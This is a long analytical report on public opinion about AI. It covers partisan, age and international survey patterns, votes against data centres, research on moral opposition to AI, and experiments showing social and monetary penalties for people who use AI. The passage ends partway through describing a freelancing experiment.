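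Distrust of the government could produce much the same pattern without any cue from party leaders, because someone who thinks the people in charge are reckless has more reason to fear a technology those people are supposed to regulate. If a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028 and keeps Trump's AI policy, the distrust explanation predicts that concern about AI will fall among Democrats and rise among Republicans, along with their distrust of the government. The cue explanation predicts that opinion will change only when party leaders change what they say about AI.

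A third possibility is that the public argument about AI has shifted to subjects that already divided the parties. Labow reports that Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to want the government to keep AI under human control and to protect workers, but further apart on environmental harm and competition with other countries. As news coverage turned to data centres' electricity use and a race with China, Democrats may have heard more that worried them and Republicans more that they could support. This would explain why opinion moved in both parties, but nobody seems to have tested it.

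Some people also change parties. If a Republican who is worried about AI starts calling herself a Democrat, the gap widens even though her opinion of AI hasn't changed. Pew surveys its panel members regularly, so its researchers could check this by following people who were Republicans in 2023.

Partisan sorting on AI has begun but has not gone very far. The parties have switched positions on two questions, general concern about AI and confidence in the government to regulate it, and they are 15 to 24 points apart on several others. But about half of Republicans are still more concerned than excited about AI. The Republican pollster Bill McInturff, whose firm helped conduct an NBC News poll in March 2026, said in a story reposted by The Greek Courier (2026) that the issue was "up for grabs" between the parties. Six months later, public trust on AI was still up for grabs between them, though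 opinion on how dangerous AI is was less so.

### Age

Young adults are no longer the age group least worried about AI. The table shows the share of each age group that told Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited about it.

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
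| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

In 2023 the oldest group was 19 points more concerned than the youngest, but by 2026 the difference was 4 points. Excitement among adults under 30 fell from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern has fallen in every survey since 2023, by 12 points in all. In the *Times*/Siena poll, voters aged 45 to 64 trusted Republicans over Democrats on AI by 15 points, while those under 30 preferred Democrats by 32. The rise in concern among the young and the fall in late middle age are therefore probably partly connected to the party reversal.

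Young Democrats can't account for all of the 10-point rise among Democrats. If a quarter of Democrats are under 30 and their numbers rose 13 points since 2023, as they did among other young adults, they would explain only about 3 of those 10 points.

The members of an age group also change over time. Between 2023 and 2026, about a quarter of the group aged 18 to 29 turned 30, and new adults replaced them. For this turnover alone to explain the group's 13-point rise in concern, the newcomers would have had to be 52 points more concerned than the people they replaced, which is hardly credible. Most of the rise must have come from young adults who changed their minds.

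Worry about jobs is a likely reason for the growing concern among under-30s, but people aged 30 to 49 are about as pessimistic about jobs. The share of under-30s who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Among people aged 30 to 49, it rose from 66% to 74%, yet their general concern grew by only 4 points. Perhaps the same forecast is more frightening to someone who is still looking for a first job. But the young don't stand out much even when asked about their own prospects. In the Axios Harris poll, 42% of Generation Z, the generation now in its teens and twenties, expected AI to harm their own job opportunities and wages, compared with 33% of millennials, 39% of Generation X and 37% of baby boomers.

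Most adults under 30 use chatbots, so lack of experience with AI doesn't explain their views. Pew Research Center reports that they are as likely to say these tools hurt their creativity as to say the tools help it.

### Gender, education and class

Women are more negative about AI than men. In the NBC News poll, women aged 18 to 49 gave AI a net favourability (the positive share minus the negative share) of minus 41, while men over 50 gave it plus 2. Voters aged 18 to 34 gave it minus 44. These are the most extreme results among many small groups, and chance tends to exaggerate such extremes. The direction of the gender gap is well supported, however. Half of men and 36% of women told Pew in June 2026 that it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI. In the *Times*/Siena poll, men preferred Republicans on AI by 14 points and women preferred Democrats by 6.

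Education has a less simple relation to opinion. In Pew's June survey, 62% of Americans with a bachelor's degree and 46% of those without one expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Graduates were also more in favor of American leadership in AI, by 50% to 39%. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, however, people with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI. This may be because people who expect AI's benefits to go mostly to the better-off can still be fairly relaxed about it if they think they will be among them.

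There is less evidence on income. Upper-class voters in the NBC poll gave AI a net rating of plus 2, the same as men over 50 and higher than any other group. Wealthy people have more to gain from rising share prices and less to lose from a period without work, but they also tend to be older, and a comparison by class alone can't separate the effect of wealth from that of age.

### Richer and poorer countries

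Americans are unusually worried about AI by international standards. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries, and *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports whether adults in those countries were more concerned or more excited. Across the 25 countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% felt both equally and 16% were more excited. About half of adults were more concerned than excited in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. In 15 of the countries, the largest group felt both equally.

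Some of the variation between countries is related to wealth. Pew repeated the survey in 2026 in 37 countries, and *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries and had grown in some places. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) notes that people in high-income countries are more likely than those in middle-income ones to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. More of high-income countries' jobs are in offices, where chatbots are most obviously useful, although the survey doesn't show that this is the reason.

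National income alone does not explain how worried a country is about AI. South Korea is rich, but only 16% of its adults were mainly concerned in 2025, according to eWeek's *Americans Most Worried About AI’s Global Impact*. That was lower than India's 19%. Brazil, a middle-income country, was about as worried as the United States.

The British research firm Public First asked people in 15 countries whether AI would make society better or worse (GZERO Media, 2026). The United States and Canada were the most negative, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigeria was the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. Brazil's position need not contradict Pew's result, because Pew asked about people's feelings and Public First asked about AI's effect on society. GZERO Media links the optimism in developing countries to hopes that AI will bring economic growth and wider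 access to opportunities.

Some of the difference between rich and poor countries may come from who answers the surveys. Poushter and colleagues found that people who seldom use the internet are more likely to be concerned about AI. In a country where many people are rarely online, a survey that reaches mainly frequent internet users will make the public look more optimistic than it is. The distortion would be smaller in Canada or Germany, where more people are online regularly.

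Neither Pew's survey of 25 countries nor Public First's survey included China, so they can't show whether people there are as optimistic about AI as people in India and Vietnam. eWeek reports that 60% of respondents in Pew's survey had little or no trust in China to regulate AI effectively, and 48% said the same of the United States. By contrast, 55% trusted their own government to do so, though only 22% did in Greece.

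### Experts and the public

Pew has also compared the American public with people who work on AI. Its *Methodology* describes a survey of experts based in the United States, alongside its usual survey of adults, and 30 long interviews with experts who had taken part. *Americans see lots of reasons to worry about AI, Pew survey finds* reports that 51% of the public were more concerned than excited, while 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned. The article calls the two groups virtually mirror images, which is true of their leading answers, but more than half of the experts did not say they were more excited than concerned.

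Experts and the public both worried about false information, impersonation with faked video or audio, and misuse of personal data. They differed most noticeably on jobs, which troubled the public far more. The experts were hopeful about medicine and about handing repetitive tasks to machines.

Pew drew its experts from authors and presenters at recent AI conferences. This is a sensible way to find people who know the subject, but it isn't a random sample of all experts, because no list of them exists. It leaves out engineers who build AI products but never publish, and economists or teachers who know a great deal about how AI affects their fields. People who think a technology will do great harm are also less likely to make a career of it. The gap between experts and the public may therefore reflect experts' knowledge of which fears are unrealistic, or it may reflect the kind of person who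 chooses to work on AI and benefits from it. When Pew asked, an AI researcher had less cause than a translator to worry about being replaced. The public's 51% dates from August 2024, and the comparison doesn't cover experts' views of the much more capable systems released since then.

### The votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count cited in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). Voters sided against the data centres on nearly every measure. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, 2026).

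These results support the polls in which most Americans opposed a data centre in their area. The votes are in some ways better evidence than the polls, because a town that votes against a data centre may give up tax revenue and construction work, while a poll respondent gives up nothing. The ballot is also secret, so voters had no interviewer or neighbour to impress. But because it is secret, the votes can't show how anyone would have fared by speaking against a data centre at a town meeting.

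The near-clean sweep makes voters look more united than they were. If 60% of voters in each of the 41 places had opposed data centres, the industry would have lost every vote even with 40% support. The places were also atypical, because residents rarely organise a vote about a data centre unless somebody wants to build one and enough of them object. The count leaves out towns that are content with their data centre or have never been offered one.

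The votes on data centres are an even poorer measure of opinion on AI. Capital B reports that opponents objected to utility bills, water use and air pollution, and in Annenberg's survey heavy users of AI were almost as likely as non-users to oppose a local data centre. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous might also vote for a data centre because the town needs the money and the company would otherwise build it in the next county.

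Party seems to matter less here, too. Rothschild writes that both parties were struggling with the "immense unpopularity" of data centres before the election, when their voters were more than 20 points apart on how serious the risks of AI are. If opposition to data centres mainly expressed fear of AI, one would expect voters to be similarly divided over them. A stricter test would compare these results with votes on other buildings that use as much power and water, such as aluminium smelters, to see whether the connection with AI further reduces support for a project.

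## How much opposition to AI is a moral conviction

Polls on whether people are worried about AI don't separate moral objections from practical ones. A woman who opposes a data centre because of her electricity bill might change her mind if the company offered to pay it. A man who thinks it wrong for a machine to sentence criminals might still object however accurate the machine became. Psychologists would call his attitude a moral conviction because he bases it on right and wrong rather than practical advantage.

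### Asking what would change people's minds

One way to measure moral conviction is to ask people how much their position on an issue reflects their core moral beliefs, usually on a scale from "not at all" to "very much". The answers depend on what each person counts as moral. Another way is to ask whether anything would change their minds. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) did this in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, using a survey that asked Americans to agree or disagree with four statements about genetically engineering plants and animals.

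| Statement (partly paraphrased) | What it tests |
|---|---|
| "I do not oppose this" | Whether the person is an opponent at all |
| This should be "prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks" | Consequence insensitivity |
| Allowing some of this is as wrong as allowing twice as much | Quantity insensitivity |
| This would still be wrong in a country whose people all accepted it | Universalism |

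The researchers classed people as absolute opponents if they opposed genetic engineering and wanted it prohibited whatever the benefits. Of the 803 people who gave consistent answers, 64% were opponents, and 71% of those opponents (46% of all 803) were absolute.

People readily give this kind of answer. In the same survey, 72% were absolutely opposed to fishing in a way that kills dolphins. Inbar, Scott and Rozin later found in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* that 93% of French opponents and 87% of German opponents of genetically engineered food wanted it prohibited regardless of risks and benefits. When nearly every opponent of something agrees with a statement, that statement may measure little more than opposition.

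### Headlines and surveys about AI

Yoel Inbar, who worked on both food surveys, also contributed to *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by the psychologists Victória Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues. In the first of its four studies, they measured moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. AI headlines were about as moralised as those on genetically modified organisms and vaccines, whose moral opponents psychologists have studied for years. Another version of the preprint adds that moral language surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E.

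Headlines are weak evidence of what readers think. Editors choose the words, and a headline about a copyright lawsuit can be full of moral language even if neither the editor nor the reader objects to AI. The surges in moral language may mean that new products provoked moral reactions, but they would also have appeared if journalists had started covering people harmed by AI and those blamed for the harm.

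The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several applications of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6% and 44% of participants opposed each application outright. Most of these opponents said their view didn't depend on the benefits, how much the application was used or what people in other countries thought.

"Most" here means most opponents, not most Americans. If 44% of people oppose an application and most of them would do so whatever its benefits, that group makes up between 22% and 44% of the public. For an application that 6% oppose, it makes up between 3% and 6%. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues describe the opponents as few, which is fair for 6% but hard to justify for 44%.

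Even the most unpopular application of AI seems to provoke less absolute opposition than genetic engineering did. Scott and colleagues found that 46% of participants were absolute opponents of genetic engineering. The share for the AI application would be 44% if all its opponents were consequence-insensitive. That small difference means little, because the figures come from different samples, years apart. But the share for AI is probably well below 44%, despite the similar tone of the headlines.

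Opponents of some applications are also more absolute than opponents of others. In an early version of the preprint, which covered four applications, most opponents of AI art, AI companionship and legal AI disregarded risks and benefits. Chatbots were the exception. People who object to chatbots may be more likely to have practical complaints, such as wrong answers, that a better chatbot would resolve.

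### A single factor

Participants who moralised one application of AI also tended to moralise the others. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that this pattern was best described by a single latent factor, a quantity that can't be observed directly but is inferred from the way answers go together. They inferred a general tendency to moralise AI, much as a teacher might infer a general ability in mathematics if pupils who do well in algebra also do well in geometry and statistics.

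In such a model, a person's answer about each application reflects partly the general tendency and partly something specific to that application. An application's loading is the correlation between answers about it and the general tendency. If AI art and legal AI both had loadings of 0.8, the model would predict a correlation between the two answers of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. With loadings of 0.3, the correlation would be only 0.09, and knowing what someone thought of AI art would barely help in guessing what they thought of legal AI.

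The researchers interpret the single factor as a general moral sentiment rather than a set of separate judgements about risks and benefits. This is plausible, since a person who weighed each application on its own merits might approve of AI in law offices and reject it in art. But the factor shows only that attitudes to different applications share something, which could be a general belief that need not be moral. For example, someone who distrusts the companies behind AI, or who believes that AI makes too many mistakes, has a reason to oppose all AI products.

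### A task with something to lose

People can object to AI in a survey without giving anything up, so the researchers invited earlier participants back, 75 and 573 days after the surveys, for a grading task in which using AI would have benefited them. An increase of one standard deviation in the original moralisation score was associated with a 42% decrease in AI use.

A standard deviation measures how far people's scores typically lie from the average. If scores follow a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above the average moralises AI more than about 84% of participants do. The 42% fall is a proportion of the original amount, not 42 percentage points, so if people with average scores used AI for 50 out of 100 pieces of work, those one standard deviation higher would use it for about 29.

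This is the best evidence in the preprint that the survey answers were sincere, because people who merely enjoyed sounding firm would have had little reason to give up a benefit months later. A passing mood is also an unlikely explanation for the scores, at least for the participants who came back after more than a year and a half.

It doesn't show that moral conviction caused the reluctance. People who moralise AI have probably used it less, so some may have avoided it because they were unsure how to get good results. Others may have thought AI grades badly. Grading also raises its own moral question, because someone might happily use a chatbot to plan a holiday but think a person's work deserves a human reader. Separating these possibilities would require comparing people with the same experience of AI and the same opinion of its accuracy, preferably on several kinds of task.

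### Do people mean "no matter how great the benefits"?

The psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein doubt that people describe themselves accurately when they say something should be prohibited no matter how great its benefits. In *No Absolutism Here* (2016), they use the example of child prostitution. Nearly everyone would say it should be prohibited whatever its benefits, but people oppose it because it harms children, and they give the absolute answer because they can't picture a world in which it does good. An opponent of genetically modified food who believes it causes cancer may be equally unable to picture a safe version.

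Gray and Schein also reanalysed the original food data. Among absolute opponents, the perceived risk of the food predicted support for regulation much more strongly than disgust did (coefficients of 0.56 and 0.08). Perceived risk also predicted absolutists' views slightly better than other people's, which would be very odd if absolutists were really indifferent to harm. But the correlation could also arise because people who already think something is wrong come to believe that it is dangerous. Scott and colleagues had raised this possibility about beliefs on genetic modification generally.

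A more direct test is to change the question and see whether the answers change. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* reports five studies of this kind. When the researchers clarified the question and screened out people who couldn't validly answer it, absolutism fell almost to zero. When they helped opponents imagine a world in which the food was safe and useful, most were willing to welcome it there. The screening is open to challenge, since someone who refuses to imagine safe modified food could be either confused or an absolutist. The opponents who changed their answer after imagining the food to be safe are stronger evidence against absolutism.

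In *Performance or Principle*, Friis and Riley (2026) tried to separate objections to automating jobs that fade as AI improves from objections that don't. According to *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, a summary from Poznań University of Economics and Business, 2,357 Americans accepted automation in about 30% of occupations with the AI of the day. When they imagined AI that was cheaper and more efficient than a person, the figure rose to 58%. A summary from Harvard adds that some occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, stayed off-limits even then.

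Much of the resistance to AI at work depends on how good AI is, but some of it apparently doesn't. As far as these sources show, nobody has published an equivalent of the five food studies for AI art or AI companions. Until someone does, the share of opponents who pick the absolute answer is best treated as an upper estimate of the share who would keep that answer if the benefits became real.

### Intuition or principle

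Opponents who sincerely object to AI on moral grounds may have reasoned their way to a principle, or they may have a strong feeling that they defend with whatever arguments are available. In an earlier version of the preprint, the authors took the single factor as support for the idea that "initial moral intuitions guide later reasoning". In the abstract of the latest version, they conclude more cautiously that resistance to AI is "partly moral in nature".

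The case that opposition to AI is intuitive rests partly on the reasons opponents gave. People who moralised AI typically justified their view in practical terms. An opponent might say that no benefit could change her mind, then explain that AI wastes water and makes mistakes. If she were told that the water use was small, she might fall back on the mistakes, and if the mistakes became rare, on the value of doing one's own work. Her position doesn't seem to depend on any of these arguments, which suggests that the feeling came first. The single factor fits this account, because a general dislike would extend to many applications.

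But people can sincerely hold one view for several reasons. An opponent of the death penalty may mention wrongful convictions, its cost and its cruelty, and a perfect forensic test would remove only the first. Practical language can also express a moral objection. "It takes illustrators' work" is a prediction about employment, but someone who says it may mean that the companies are treating illustrators unjustly. And if Gray and Schein are right, opponents who talk about harm are giving their real reasons, and they are mistaken when they say that harm doesn't matter to them.

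In *No, psychologists haven't shown that GMO opponents don't care about evidence* (2016), the philosopher Dan Hicks makes a broader objection to the food research. He points out that people can have good reasons to oppose GMOs that don't depend on whether the benefits outweigh the risks. They might think that shoppers have a right to know what they are eating, that the gains go to a few corporations while others bear the risks, or that industry has too much control over the decision.

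Some objections to AI rest on principles rather than on its results. An illustrator who objects that a company trained its image generator on her work without permission will not be satisfied to hear that the generator is useful, because its usefulness has no bearing on whether she agreed. A trade unionist may think workers should have a say before an employer automates their jobs, even if automation would make the firm richer. A defendant might want a human judge who can be held to account and can understand what a prison sentence is like, even if a machine would make fewer errors. Most people hold some principles of this kind, and holding them doesn't mean they haven't thought about the issue. Few, for example, would drop their opposition to slavery on learning that it raised output.

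Such people can still respond to evidence. The artist in the Jiang survey who gave up Midjourney did so after learning a fact about consent. A survey question about benefits would not detect this kind of response. A better test would be to tell some opponents of AI art that every artist whose work trained a generator had agreed and been paid. Opposition should then soften among those who object on grounds of consent, but not among those with a general distaste for AI.

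This test would be hardest to pass for people who cite consent as their reason but oppose every application equally, including those that use nobody's creative work. The single factor suggests that some people do this. A broader principle, such as the belief that certain tasks need human care or judgement, could apply to both AI companions and AI in the courts, though it applies less clearly to a program that checks contracts for missing clauses.

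Hicks also complained that the food researchers had asked only opponents whether their view was absolute. A supporter of AI art might say that people should be free to make it no matter how great the harm. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues did compare the reasons that supporters and opponents gave, but their measure of consequence insensitivity applies only to opponents. Without a matching question for supporters, one can't conclude that opponents of AI are more stubborn than supporters.

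*Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (Oldemburgo de Mello, 2026), a later essay from August, asks whether an absolute stance can be justified. According to Inzlicht's introduction, Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that opposing AI on principle could be reasonable, then considers whether it is, given what is known about AI and about how people moralise things. Her concession is considerable, because it means that refusing to make trade-offs is not in itself a failure of reasoning. Inzlicht makes his own sympathies plain in his introduction to her June essay, *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*, where he calls AI a "normal technology" and says that otherwise smart people lose their minds when someone praises it.

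A serious argument against absolute opposition to AI is that a conviction that ignores consequences is hard to correct if it is wrong. Many people have condemned homosexuality as wrong in itself, for example, and evidence that it harmed nobody did little to persuade them. Many philosophers who believe in rights also accept that a large enough benefit can override them, so someone who would ban AI art "no matter how great the benefits" is stricter than they are. Surveys can show how many people hold an absolute view, and perhaps how they came to hold it, but whether the view is right is an ethical question that surveys can't answer.

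### Five qualities that predict what people accept

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, by a Swedish team (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), examines why people accept some applications of AI and reject others. The team surveyed 589 Americans about 100 applications, from drafting office emails to launching nuclear weapons. Each participant saw 12 of them, ticked whether each one was risky, dishonest or unnatural and whether it benefited someone or reduced accountability, and then rated its acceptability from 1 to 7. The average ratings ran from 1.31, for letting AI decide on a nuclear launch, to 6.01, for thanking an AI assistant.

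The researchers used the share of people who ticked each quality to predict an application's average rating. They predicted the rating of each of the 100 applications with a formula fitted to the other 99, so that no formula was tested on the data that produced it. The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variance in the average ratings, compared with 69.6% for predictions based on risk and benefit alone.

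For the 40 personal uses of AI, such as asking it for advice or having a relationship with it, the fitted formula was:

acceptability = 3.90 + 2.72 × benefit − 1.59 × unnaturalness − 1.16 × dishonesty − 1.04 × risk − 0.11 × reduced accountability

If 80% of people consider a use of AI beneficial, 20% consider it unnatural, and nobody faults it in any other way, its predicted rating is about 5.8. If the share who consider it unnatural rose to 80% and the share who consider it beneficial stayed the same, the predicted rating would fall to 4.8. People can therefore accept that something is useful and still like it less for reasons unrelated to risk.

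The 91.4% is impressive, but it describes averages over about 70 people for each application, and averaging removes most of the disagreement between individuals. Only 36.7% of the variance in individual ratings came from differences between applications, so the five qualities account for roughly a third of the variance in individual ratings (0.914 × 0.367 ≈ 0.34). The list also includes some cases where objections are very easy to predict, such as a company deliberately feeding an AI false data.

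The same people ticked the qualities and gave the ratings, so someone who disliked an application may have ticked "dishonest" or "unnatural" just to express that dislike. Eriksson and colleagues checked for this by giving equal weight to the perceptions of people who accepted an application and people who rejected it, so that its popularity couldn't affect its scores. The five qualities then predicted 46.6% of the variance. This check is deliberately strict, and the true figure probably lies between this one and the unadjusted one.

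People can judge each application by its qualities and also have one general moral attitude to AI. The two studies' findings are compatible because they mostly explain different things. Suppose Ann rates AI for office emails 7, for art 5 and for romantic companionship 3, while Ben rates each two points lower. The averages are 6, 4 and 2, and the qualities of the three applications might predict them perfectly. Eriksson and colleagues explain these differences between applications. Ben's ratings are lower than Ann's only because he dislikes AI more in general, and Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues explain that difference between people.

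They do disagree about whether a general attitude replaces judgements of risk and benefit. In the Swedish team's data, people who accepted an application and people who rejected it largely agreed on which applications were risky (a correlation of 0.69), but agreed much less on which were beneficial (0.20). This could be because people who dislike an application have trouble seeing any good in it. But the benefits may also really differ from person to person, as when an AI companion comforts a lonely widower but is no use to his neighbour.

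## Experiments on how people judge those who use AI

In experiments that describe otherwise identical workers, participants usually think less of the one who used AI. This differs from objecting to AI itself, since someone can object to AI-generated art on principle and still think well of a colleague who makes it. The term "social evaluation penalty" comes from *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025). The paper reports four experiments with 4,439 participants and predictions registered in advance.

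### Expecting the penalty and receiving it

*People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes four experiments. In the first, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard tool. Those who imagined using AI expected their managers and coworkers to see them as lazier, less competent, less diligent and easier to replace. They were also less willing to tell anyone which tool they had used.

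The second experiment tested whether these fears were justified. 1,215 people read about an employee who had help from AI, help from a human coworker or no help at all. They rated the AI user as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than either of the others. The comparison with coworker help rules out the simplest explanation, that people think less of anyone who needs help. An employee who hands half a report to a colleague writes no more of it than one who hands half to a chatbot, though the two kinds of help aren't quite equivalent, since a colleague can refuse and may want a favour in return.

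The third experiment was about hiring. First, 801 people completed a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Then 1,718 others, acting as managers, chose between a candidate who used AI every day and one who never did. The managers' pay depended on how well their candidate had performed. Those who didn't use AI themselves tended to choose the non-user, while frequent users were more likely to choose the daily user. A candidate's performance didn't depend on who was hiring, so the two groups of managers can't both have had the better strategy.

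In the fourth experiment, 1,006 people judged candidates for either a manual task, such as writing notes by hand, or a digital one, such as sending personalised emails. Participants who didn't use AI thought candidates who did were lazier and therefore less suited to the work, especially if it was manual. AI can't help with writing by hand, so using it could count against candidates for that task only as a sign of their character. When the task was digital and clearly suited to AI, the penalty disappeared, and AI users were rated slightly higher.

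*Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, a summary from the Fuqua School of Business at the researchers' own university, makes the slightly stronger claim that the bias disappears among evaluators who use AI often. The average penalty across all evaluators can therefore be a poor predictor of the penalty in a particular office. Reif also told Dolan that the evaluators were reporting first impressions of strangers, and that the penalty might be weaker for an employee with a long-standing reputation for hard work.

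### The same code, rated lower

*The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,026 software engineers reviewed a piece of Python code. They were told that another engineer had written it, either with AI or without. Those who believed that the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average. The drop is modest, but the quality of the code can't explain it, because everyone saw the same code.

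The penalty was larger when the author was a woman or an older worker. Reif and her colleagues, by contrast, varied the employee's age, gender and occupation across 384 descriptions and found much the same penalty for all of them. *Unequal causes and consequences of AI use*, published in November 2026, offers a reason to expect the pattern in the study of engineers. People stereotype members of lower-status groups as less competent and less motivated, so observers may think that they use AI to cover for a weakness, but see a member of a favoured group who does the same as efficient. Stereotypes about who can program may be stronger than stereotypes about office work in general, which would explain why the two studies differ.

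The unequal penalty among engineers could also be due to chance. Even if the difference between the penalties for women and men were as large as the penalty itself, a study would need about four times as many participants to detect that difference as reliably as it detects a penalty at all. A smaller difference would require even more. The finding needs to be replicated before anyone treats it as settled.

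The penalty may still affect behaviour. TBS Graduates' *The hidden cost of using AI at work* reports that the researchers also surveyed 919 engineers, many of whom avoided AI to protect their professional image. Women and older engineers feared the penalty most and were the least likely to have adopted AI.

*Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review, describes 13 studies in which people thought workers who used AI should earn less. This held for graphic design, web design and social media posts, and for full-time, part-time and freelance workers. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* reports an experiment with 961 American office workers. They were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a colleague for a prominent project if the colleague had disclosed using AI, even though the work was identical. Atlassian sells workplace software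 and has an interest in how companies adopt AI. Its other headline figure, that evaluators rated AI users "10 times lazier", is hard to interpret because the starting number can be very small, as in a rise from 2% of evaluators to 20%.

### Love letters, code and moral character

People think worse of AI users morally as well as professionally, at least in some circumstances. *A Costly Co-Pilot*, a set of four studies with 1,219 participants in three countries, found large differences in how people judged someone who had completed a task with AI and someone who had done it alone. They thought the AI user had a worse moral character and deserved the result less, and they were less keen to cooperate with that person.

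The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* summarises six studies by Claessens, Veitch and Everett, with 3,935 British participants. Participants often thought less of people who used AI for practical tasks, such as writing computer code or planning a daily schedule, and much less of those who used it for personal ones, such as love letters, apologies and wedding vows. They saw someone who used AI for a love letter as less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier. The penalty remained even when the person finished the letter themselves, had a good reason for using AI or was honest about it.

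The difference between the two kinds of task suggests that people object to more than saved effort, since otherwise an hour saved on a schedule would look as bad as an hour saved on an apology. The effort put into an apology matters to the person who receives it. A friend who learns that a chatbot wrote one may reasonably wonder how sorry the sender was, whereas a schedule works equally well whoever drew it up. Claessens and his colleagues conclude that saving effort harms a person's reputation partly because it suggests that the person doesn't care.

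### Paying to punish AI users

Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, tested whether people would go beyond giving AI users low ratings, which is free, and spend money to punish them. They first hired 143 people in Britain to count emojis in five crowded grids, such as one with frogs scattered among broccoli, for a bonus of 20 pence per correct answer. Most of these workers could press a button to see the answer from Google's Gemini, a large language model. Then 491 other people, recruited to be representative of the British population, read about workers who had got all five answers right and decided whether to destroy part of each worker's bonus.

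Each of these deciders had 40 tokens, worth a penny apiece, and kept whatever they didn't spend. They could spend tokens to destroy some or all of a worker's 100-token bonus, though nobody gained anything from this. Each token spent destroyed five of the worker's, so wiping out the whole bonus cost 20 tokens.

When a worker had used the model for all five grids, deciders destroyed 36% of the bonus on average, giving up about 7 tokens to take 36 from the worker. AI use doesn't account for all of that, because some people in such games destroy money for no apparent reason. Workers who had no access to the model lost 9.8% of their bonus. Workers who relied on AI for everything therefore lost about 26 pence more than those without access, and deciders paid about 5 pence more to inflict the loss.

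The table shows the average share of the bonus that deciders destroyed when they knew how often the worker had used the model and when they had only the worker's own report.

| Grids solved with AI | Use observed | Use reported by the worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Punishment rose with every additional use of the model, which suggests that people reacted to how much work the model had done and not just to whether the worker had used it. But deciders varied widely in how much they punished. For workers who used the model on every grid, the median loss was 20%, so at least half of the deciders spent 4 tokens or fewer. The average is higher because some deciders destroyed far more, up to the entire bonus.

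Punishment was also cheap. Each decider made 13 decisions, and the researchers carried out one of them at random, so a decision to spend 7.2 tokens cost about half a penny on average (7.2 ÷ 13 ≈ 0.55). People who will spend half a penny to punish a stranger might not bother to complain about a colleague, though a complaint at work may also have very little downside for the person who makes it.

Niszczota and Grützner explain the punishment partly by inequity aversion, the dislike of ending up worse off than someone else, especially through an unfair process. But a decider who destroyed nothing earned £2.65 in all, which was already more than the £2.00 a worker could earn at most. Resentment of a bonus that the worker hadn't earned fits the results better than envy of the worker's total pay. The workers hadn't broken any rule, since the experimenters had supplied the button.

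Deciders destroyed 11.5% of the bonus when a worker claimed not to have used the model and 9.7% when they knew that the worker hadn't. This difference has attracted attention because it implies that honest people can suffer for other people's AI use. It is statistically significant in the researchers' model, but it comes to less than 2 pence. Workers who claimed non-use also didn't lose significantly more than workers who had never had access. Niszczota and Grützner call the situation "lose-lose", which seems too strong when a worker who claimed non-use lost about 12 pence and one who admitted to using AI throughout lost 32.

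The experiment may even have exaggerated the suspicion. Workers in the self-report condition had to say whether they had used AI, and deciders saw claims of non-use mixed at random with admissions of use. In an ordinary office, few people announce that they did their work without AI.

### Workers who ignored good advice

Fear of looking bad can also change how people work. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 Americans in July 2025 through Upwork, a freelancing website. They believed they were doing an ordinary job for a data company. Each worker sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. If an AI system disagreed, the worker could keep the original answer or switch. Workers knew that the AI was right 85% of the time.

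A human resources specialist would then rate the workers, and those with higher ratings had a better chance of a second job at double the pay. For a third of the workers, the specialist would see only how many final answers were correct. For the rest, the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told all the workers that the specialist was looking for people who would be most accurate the next time they did the same task with the same AI.

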